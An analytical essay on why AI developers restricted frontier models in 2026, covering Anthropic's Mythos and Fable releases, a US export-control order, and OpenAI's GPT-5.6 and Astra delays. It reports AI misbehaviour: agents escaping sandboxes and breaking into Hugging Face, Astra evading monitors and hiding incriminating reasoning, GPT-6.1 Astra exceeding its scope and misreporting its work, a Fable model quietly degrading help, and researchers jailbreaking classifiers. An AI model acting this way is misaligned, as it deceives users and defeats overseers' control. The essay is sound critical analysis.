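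The Economist does not compete with Anthropic, and it made a more careful case. It accepted that safety was one of the reasons for restricting such models and listed three commercial gains:

- a competitor can't distil a model that it can't reach;
- a company short of chips can admit new customers only when it has room for them;
- customers may move to the developer's own tools if independent products can't offer its best model.

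It also described exclusivity as a marketing tool. A few days after the announcement, the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get into Project Glasswing.

Blocking distillation had a real benefit. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which open-source developers, mainly in China, then distil into cheap commodities. Developers can monitor a small group of known partners for distillation much more easily than they can monitor the public.

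The argument about customers moving to Anthropic's tools is weaker in this case. Cursor, a popular coding tool that lets businesses switch between companies' models, could not offer Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's ordinary subscribers couldn't use it in Claude Code either, so the restriction gave Cursor's customers no reason to leave. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* raises the related possibility that developers will keep their best models to themselves and use them to build software nobody else can match. Anthropic did not do this for long, since it put Fable 5 on sale in June to everyone, including its competitors' suppliers.

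A shortage of chips explains why Anthropic admitted few customers, but not whom it chose or what it let them do. If chips had been the only constraint, the company could have sold access to Mythos Preview to the highest bidders for any purpose. Instead it chose organisations that maintain widely used software, including the Linux Foundation, a launch partner. It restricted them to cybersecurity work and let them start for free.

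The free credits cost Anthropic little. The $100 million was the list price of the tokens rather than the cost of producing them, and it equaled a little more than one day's revenue at Anthropic's May rate. In return, several of the largest companies in the world announced that they were using its model. Anthropic had few chips to spare, so it probably also lost few sales by withholding Mythos Preview from other customers.

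### "Compute is not a constraint"

In late April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which around 50 already had. The Wall Street Journal first reported the objection, and Bloomberg confirmed it with an unnamed official, according to The Next Web. The administration worried that the model would be misused and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of it. The National Security Agency was among the model's users.

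The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed deals for more, but much of it would take time to arrive.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The spokesperson was responding to a report about 70 more organisations, not to the critics' whole case. Anthropic could well have had enough chips for 120 organisations and far too few for the public. The statement therefore doesn't conflict with the leaked draft, in which the company had written about the cost of a general release. It also does little to explain why there was no general release in April.

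If the spokesperson meant the statement more broadly, it was hard to believe, because Anthropic was still limiting subscribers' use at busy hours and stopped only when it rented SpaceX's data centre in May. The Next Web also reported that the company was considering raising money partly to pay for enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale.

The administration was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's capacity, because it was a customer that wanted to protect its own access. It was also in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the United States normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Even so, the officials' objection shows that in late April the government was preventing wider access, while Anthropic wanted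 to more than double the number of organisations that had it.

### Why the timing test fails

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, to Glasswing's members. The release date does little to explain why access was restricted in April, because the circumstances relevant to each of the usual motives had changed by June.

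| Motive | What changed between 7 April and 9 June |
|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Anthropic built new safeguard classifiers, and its partners had nine weeks to repair their software |
| Saving compute | Anthropic rented SpaceX's data centre and cut the price of a Mythos-class model by 60% |
| Avoiding legal trouble | The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June |
| Protecting secrets | Anthropic built a classifier against distillation |
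| Product strategy | OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing |

The compute explanation fits these events very well. In March Anthropic wrote that it would make the model much more efficient before any general release. In June it released a model priced 60% below Mythos Preview, although Mythos 5 was about as strong as Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. A price cut doesn't prove that the model had become cheaper to run, but a company short of chips would be unlikely to cut its price so far unless it had.

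The safety explanation fits equally well. In April Anthropic had made wider release depend on better safeguards, and by June it had them. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune that it was releasing Fable 5 "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the release came just over a week after Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing. A successful launch can help a company that is about to sell shares, so the timing also fits a purely financial explanation.

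The effort Anthropic put into the safeguards suggests that they were more than an excuse. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers under a bug bounty, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic released the model anyway, saying that it was probably impossible to rule out such methods completely.

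Anthropic was also in a hurry. It wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Fable 5 therefore passed most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. These safeguards suggest that Anthropic cared about misuse, but it apparently had other concerns too, because it could have waited a few more months and built better classifiers.

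The release of Fable 5 in June suggests that a chip shortage wasn't the only reason Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to approved customers in April. Chips were still short in June, and Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions within two weeks for that reason. But it still released the model to the public and limited how much people could use it. It could have done the same with Mythos Preview in April, with a high price and tight usage caps.

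### One model, one price, two kinds of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 make a much cleaner comparison because they share the same underlying model and price but differ in their safeguards. When a member of the public asks Fable 5 to write an exploit, a classifier detects the request and Opus 4.8 answers instead. A Glasswing partner who asks Mythos 5 gets an answer from Mythos 5 itself.

Serving cost can't explain this difference. An answer would take about the same amount of computing for a bank's security team as for a teenager. The blocked requests also aren't the most expensive to serve. A programmer can have Fable 5 rewrite a huge codebase overnight, while a short question about breaking into a server goes to the weaker model.

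Anthropic saves some money when Opus 4.8 answers, because it is a cheaper model, but early data showed that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If Opus 4.8 costs half as much to run, in line with its price, and handles the whole of each of those sessions, the saving is at most 2.5% of the total cost. Anthropic also has to run its classifiers on the other 95% of sessions, so saving chips is not a plausible reason to design such a system.

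Outsiders can't see the actual costs, but the two products run on the same model, so any difference must come from the safeguards, which should make Fable 5 slightly more expensive to run on ordinary requests. Compute cost is very unlikely to explain the limits that remained after June, though ruling it out completely would require access to the company's accounts.

Product strategy remains a plausible explanation. A company can divide a product into tiers to please its best customers, and Glasswing's members include some of the largest businesses in the world. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. A smaller security firm might need Mythos 5 just as much, but Penn said there was no clear timeline for wider access, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

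Two features of the arrangement make it an odd way to earn money, though. Anthropic doesn't charge more for Mythos 5, so customers can't pay to avoid the limits, and a company trying to profit from a premium tier would normally charge extra for it. The exemptions also depend on the type of danger. Cyber partners get a model without the cyber safeguards, while selected biologists were to get one without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place. If Anthropic had wanted to reward good customers, it would have had little reason to keep the cyber safeguards on for a drug company's researchers.

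Another limit in Fable 5 looked more self-interested. At launch, the model gave weaker help with research on building highly capable AI without notifying users. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the system so that Fable 5 refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user either way.

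Anthropic may have had a safety reason for this limit, since it lists the automation of AI research among the catastrophic risks it monitors. But its competitors are among those who most want help building advanced AI, and slowing them down benefits Anthropic whether or not it prevents a catastrophe. The secrecy made the commercial explanation more likely. An honest researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who gets a poor answer without warning may waste weeks on it.

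None of this settles why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, when there was no public version of the model to compare it with. Safety and limited compute were probably each reason enough. Anthropic had written that it wouldn't release the model generally until the model was more efficient, so it would likely have waited even if Mythos Preview had been harmless. It also kept the cyber limits in June, when cost no longer explained them, so it would likely have restricted those abilities in April even with plenty of chips. Without the shortage, however, it might have released something like Fable 5 sooner.

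### The export-control order

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government intervened. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

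This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details about the government's concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

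Anthropic replied that this was hardly dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the added risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so rivals and security researchers with the report could check its claim.

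Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a commercial product, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, also wanted such decisions to follow clear rules and warned against "impulse and political favoritism", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The dispute with the Pentagon also left the government's motive open to doubt.

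*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* links the order to Anthropic's own warnings. It opposes the export controls and does not accept that Anthropic had built anything like a bomb, but it argues that a company that issues such warnings makes the government more likely to agree and act. The episode should slightly weaken the marketing theory, because Anthropic may have gained publicity from describing its model as dangerous but then lost its best product for almost three weeks. But Anthropic probably did not expect this in April, so the loss reveals little about its motive then.

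To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. By Anthropic's own account, any customer could do what the method does with a cheaper model, and the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Legal pressure explains this part of the restriction much better than fear of misuse does.

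The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, a dedicated team and computing power for joint research.

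The division between the two versions continued on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable's base price did not change, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But Anthropic no longer decided alone who could use the less restricted version. It had planned from the start to expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the government, and when it restored Fable 5 it was still negotiating over access for the rest of Glasswing's members at home and abroad. An organisation still without access may be waiting for Anthropic to judge it safe or for officials in Washington to agree.

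## GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: restrictions that cost OpenAI sales

Two weeks after the export-control order on Anthropic, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Over the next three months it also delayed GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently on its own initiative. OpenAI sells access to its models, so each decision could cost it money. A loss is good evidence of a safety motive only if the company chose it and expected it to outweigh the benefits.

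### GPT-5.6: a limit the government asked for

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, its flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown the US government its plans in advance. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were.

Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which developers would show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's executives said this process did not exist yet. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the executives sent the White House a list of customers and received feedback on it, but could not explain how officials made their choices.

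OpenAI complied, but wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and other users. TechCentral reported that Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

When a government requests a restriction, the developer's compliance is weak evidence of its own motive, because a company that doesn't care about harm has nearly as much reason to comply as one that does. In the inequality from the first section, a developer loses *c* by restricting a model, gains *b* in reputation, and values avoiding harm at *h*. Let *g* be what it expects to lose by refusing the government. An indifferent developer restricts the model if *b* + *g* > *c*, and a caring one does if *b* + *g* + *h* > *c*. If *g* alone exceeds *c*, both restrict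 it regardless of *h*.

In June, *g* was large and *c* was fairly small. A government order had taken Anthropic's two best models offline, and OpenAI expected to release GPT-5.6 to everyone within weeks. Sol was out by 20 July, so the wait lasted at most 24 days.

OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dangerous capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. But OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as a safety reason of its own for a phased release. It might therefore have released Sol in steps anyway, though its objection suggests it would have moved faster or chosen its own customers.

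Serving cost is a weak explanation for the preview. In the same announcement, OpenAI cited capacity as the reason for a different limit, saying that a very fast version of Sol, running on Cerebras chips, would go to selected customers first "as we expand capacity". Legal exposure over the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, can't explain the preview either, because the break-in happened later, in July.

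The precedent of officials delaying a release worried investors more than the few weeks of lost sales did. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky calls the government's involvement "hugely bearish", because investors may value AI companies less if officials can delay their best products. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to object, even if it sincerely believed the process would hurt defenders.

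### The July incidents and the first training pause

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. According to Fortune (2026), the Hugging Face incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, but not Astra. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model.

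The incidents led to the first of two pauses in training.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's step |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shuts down a service used for training; a two-week pause in some training follows the Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Says it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and pauses work on it that doesn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Describes the two-week pause and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
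| 28 August | Restarts a large training run |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Begins a second pause |
| 28 September | Says it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumes training |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also reported that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A fixed number of chips can therefore do about one-sixth less work when those models are monitored.

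OpenAI also had a selfish reason for the pause. It shut down the training service on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The weakness could expose unreleased models and private data, so OpenAI had reason to repair it even without any concern for outsiders.

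Concern about legal liability would also explain the pause well. Another break-in could have exposed OpenAI to more legal claims and would have made the first look like negligence. Members of Congress were calling for new controls on AI, and the Federal Trade Commission was looking into the large developers. OpenAI paused straight after the breach, but a company worried about either safety or lawsuits would be expected to do that, so the pause is weak evidence of a safety motive.

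OpenAI lost research time during the pause, but customers kept its existing products. The company told Fortune (2026) that work on customer-facing products was continuing. Anthropic said at the time that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies could therefore end up on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. Falling behind just before a listing could have hurt OpenAI, but another break-in would also have hurt its share price.

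### GPT-6 Astra: a general release with reserved cyber functions

OpenAI classifies a model's cyber capability as Critical if, without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

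OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, and said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. The delay is therefore better evidence than the GPT-5.6 preview. It is still imperfect, because the administration was working out how to evaluate new models, and OpenAI may have preferred to slow down before officials told it to.

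OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards at this level, whereas Anthropic's policy had not required it to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI had publicly committed itself in 2023, and ignoring the rule would have been embarrassing. But it also decided for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough. It deserves credit for acting on preliminary results, because it could have spent another month testing before rating Astra.

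A Critical rating also advertises a model's strength. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed the rating on 1 September, reported that Astra had a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws and had used two previously unknown flaws in another test. This ability to exploit flaws would attract security companies and alarm other people.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced an earlier date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 27 days was delay. It released the general model to the public but limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

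Some of the safeguards could interrupt paying customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms could slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user might have to review an action before Astra could continue, while a task run through the API would stop. A company selling an agent for long unattended jobs has a strong reason to avoid such interruptions, so OpenAI's decision to accept them is better evidence of concern than its warnings are.

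Saving compute can't explain these limits. OpenAI monitors all customer work in which Astra uses tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI cut the price of Astra's successor by 20% in November, but InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company also tightened its filters for dangerous requests. A limit meant to save compute should have loosened when the model became cheaper to run.

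Liability and product strategy are harder to rule out. If Astra had helped a criminal break into a hospital so soon after the Hugging Face incident, courts and Congress might well have shown OpenAI little sympathy. Vetted security teams are also valuable customers. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still expanding the Daybreak programme in November, so the limits could separate customers by level of access as well as protect the public.

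OpenAI was also willing to release Astra with some serious problems unsolved. It acknowledged that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes did. Transformer described Astra as a dangerously powerful model that researchers "can't understand or confidently control". Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

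The best defence of the release is that Astra behaved better than the model it would replace. In a simulated version of the July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for cyber assistance, compared with Sol's 59%. Moving customers from Sol to Astra might therefore reduce the risk of an agent acting on its own. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and Transformer's criticism also draws on the AI Security Institute's findings. Even an accurate comparison wouldn't cover misuse, where a more capable model can do more damage despite behaving better.

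### GPT-6.1 Astra and the second pause

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

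NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model also tried to use external tools when that could be unsafe. It had improved in other ways, and gave up less often on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off and the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope".

OpenAI's explanation is fairly believable, partly because it was so unflattering. Shortly before its developer conference, where it had previously launched products, OpenAI was telling its customers that its next flagship model misreported its own work. If the real problem had been a shortage of chips, OpenAI could have said so, as it had before, and lost less trust.

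However, a purely commercial company might also have shelved this model. If a programmer asks an agent to repair a payment system and run the tests, the agent might change a second system without permission and report that every test passed after running only half of them. The programmer may then lose money, blame OpenAI and cancel the subscription. Safety, liability and product quality were therefore all reasons to shelve the model, and the Hugging Face incident strengthened the liability motive. Altman had also joined calls that month for slower development, so launching a less obedient model would have looked hypocritical.

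The second training pause may also have made an October launch difficult. It began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI would have needed both of these to correct GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour and test it again, so it may have given up less by shelving the model than the original schedule suggests. But the pause lasted 11 days, which explains a delay better than a cancellation.

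OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the company's own settings, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training on 1 October. This sequence fits the stated reason for the pause well.

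The public had to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how the pause ended. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system in a separate pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that its legal exposure went well beyond Hugging Face.

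### How much OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had other models to sell while it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra remained its flagship, and by mid-November it had also released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the newer generation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's prices of $8 and $40 were 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, so GPT-6 Astra must have cost $10 and $50.

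OpenAI could lose revenue even when a customer used another of its models instead. If GPT-6.1 Astra had sold at GPT-6 Astra's price, a business that would have spent $100 on it would have spent $20 on the same number of tokens from GPT-6.1 Sol, or the full $100 if it stayed with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also saved the cost of serving any usage it lost.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). GPT-6.1 Astra could have come out on any day in October, so its customers waited between 17 and 47 days for a successor. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned *R* a day, and OpenAI's other models kept a share *s* of that revenue, the company lost (1 − *s*) × *R* × *T* over *T* days. If *R* were $10 million and *s* were 80%, both invented figures, the loss would be between $34 million and $94 million. OpenAI has not disclosed the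 real value of either.

It is easier to see that OpenAI fell behind competitors than how much revenue it lost. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra's launch, Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on an overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. When GPT-6.2 arrived, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and GPT-6 Astra about 57. OpenAI therefore spent part of the autumn selling a flagship that ranked behind two competitors' models. GPT-6.1 Astra might have narrowed the gap, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

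GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, still behind Fable 5.2, and completed the index's tasks for an average of $4.00 each, down from $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. The prospect of a cheaper model could explain why OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra rather than postponing it, but not why it described its own model as deceptive. If OpenAI's stated reason was the real one, GPT-6.2 Astra should stay within its instructions and report its work more honestly than GPT-6.1 Astra did. Customers can test GPT-6.2 Astra but can't compare it with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released.

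## How far voluntary restrictions can be relied on

OpenAI apparently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own initiative, so it could have reversed the decision a week later. Anyone who relies on a voluntary restriction needs some idea of what would lead the developer to lift it.

### Adding up the reasons

A developer will keep a voluntary restriction as long as the combined benefits outweigh the revenue it gives up. Those benefits are the value it places on avoiding harm, the compute it saves, the liability it avoids, the value of the secrets it keeps, and any gain from publicity or pricing.

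The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which secrets and publicity are worth nothing.

| | Before new chips arrive | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 40 | 40 |
| Compute saved | 50 | 10 |
| Liability avoided | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 70 |
| Revenue forgone | 100 | 100 |
| Decision | Keep the limit | Lift it |

The developer lifts the limit even though the model is as dangerous as before and the developer still puts the harm at 40. New chips would probably also increase the revenue the developer gives up by keeping the limit, because it could serve more customers, so it would lift the limit even sooner.

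Several overlapping reasons make a restriction more likely to last only if together they exceed what is needed to sustain it. In the example, the developer needs all three reasons, since without the liability the total would have been 90 from the start, too low to sustain the limit. If the liability had been worth 70, the total would have fallen from 160 to 120 when the chips arrived, and the limit would have survived.

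However, one event can weaken several reasons for a limit at once. Suppose preventing harm is worth 40 to a developer, saving compute 50, avoiding liability 20 and protecting secrets 50, for a total of 160. A rival then releases a similar model. The developer can now prevent less harm by waiting, so that figure falls to 20, and protecting its secrets is worth only 10, which brings the total to 100. If the revenue forgone rises to 120 because customers are leaving for the rival, the developer drops the limit, even though it had looked safe by a wide margin.

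Nobody outside a company can measure these quantities, and its executives probably don't add them up either. The sum is still a useful reminder that *h* is the harm as the developer values it. If the public would value the same harm at 400, the developer's decision doesn't change unless something makes it account for the other 360.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

A public promise gives a company another reason to keep a restriction, because the company may lose the trust of its staff, customers and regulators if it breaks the promise. In the example above, the total after the new chips was 30 less than the revenue forgone, so a promise would preserve the limit if the company would lose more than 30 by breaking it. But a company can also rewrite a promise, which may do it less harm than breaking one.

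Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

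Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists some of the stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, as recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to keep the protections it already has, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. If it paused while others carried on, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research". The old policy also gave it an incentive not to recognize danger, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

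Anthropic was in effect arguing that a pause by one company would prevent little harm and might even cause some. A company could well believe this sincerely, but any developer with a competitor can make the same argument, and outsiders can hardly test it.

Anthropic's pledge had been conditional from the beginning. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

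Some readers thought the earlier wording had promised more. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an older description of such commitments, in which developers would delay a model "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be strange if this had an unstated exception for cases where other companies weren't delaying. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding.

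They have mixed views of the change. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have prompted governments to act. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a report and then justifying the release won't have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting that came with them. Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on what competitors did, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

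However, they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcome the Risk Reports that Anthropic now has to publish every three to six months, which cover some models it uses only internally. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if those safeguards are more effective and cost about the same.

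Their preference for honesty is reasonable, because a promise that a company won't keep falsely reassures the public. But the episode suggests that a company can withdraw a promise with little commercial harm. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and May 2026, so any loss of customers over the rewrite was too small to show in that figure.

Anthropic has changed its rules before when they proved inconvenient. In its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days late. The new version of its policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That may well have been sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting such a small breach. Still, it was free to extend a deadline it had missed.

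The log also records that on 2 April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it to. Five days later it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which by its own account the policy hadn't required either. Anthropic cited the danger of cyber operations, but version 3.0 of the policy had removed all references to them.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

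OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an explicit rule for what happens when a competitor is less careful. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may make the change only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
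- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. But OpenAI would have to announce the change, so outsiders could at least object, and the conditions are fairly strict as written.

The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions for relaxing its safeguards. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 50% and still be more protective than the rival. This would add little risk if nearly all attackers already used the rival's model, but it could add a lot if that model were less capable or harder to get. OpenAI would be estimating that risk while losing customers to the rival.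 A third company with the same rule could then cite two weakly protected models as grounds for relaxing its own safeguards.

The framework's requirements are also open to dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping a required safeguard when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The framework requires protection against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model at that level widely inside the company. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do.

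Both readings have some basis in the text. The requirement has no such exception, but the risk description next to it mentions long-range autonomy. Whoever writes an ambiguous rule and also judges compliance with it is likely to choose the lenient reading. A critic had concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's strictest rule is that if a model reaches Critical, the most dangerous level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But when Astra seemed close to that level in August 2026, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new security requirements. It was still putting those requirements in place on 18 August.

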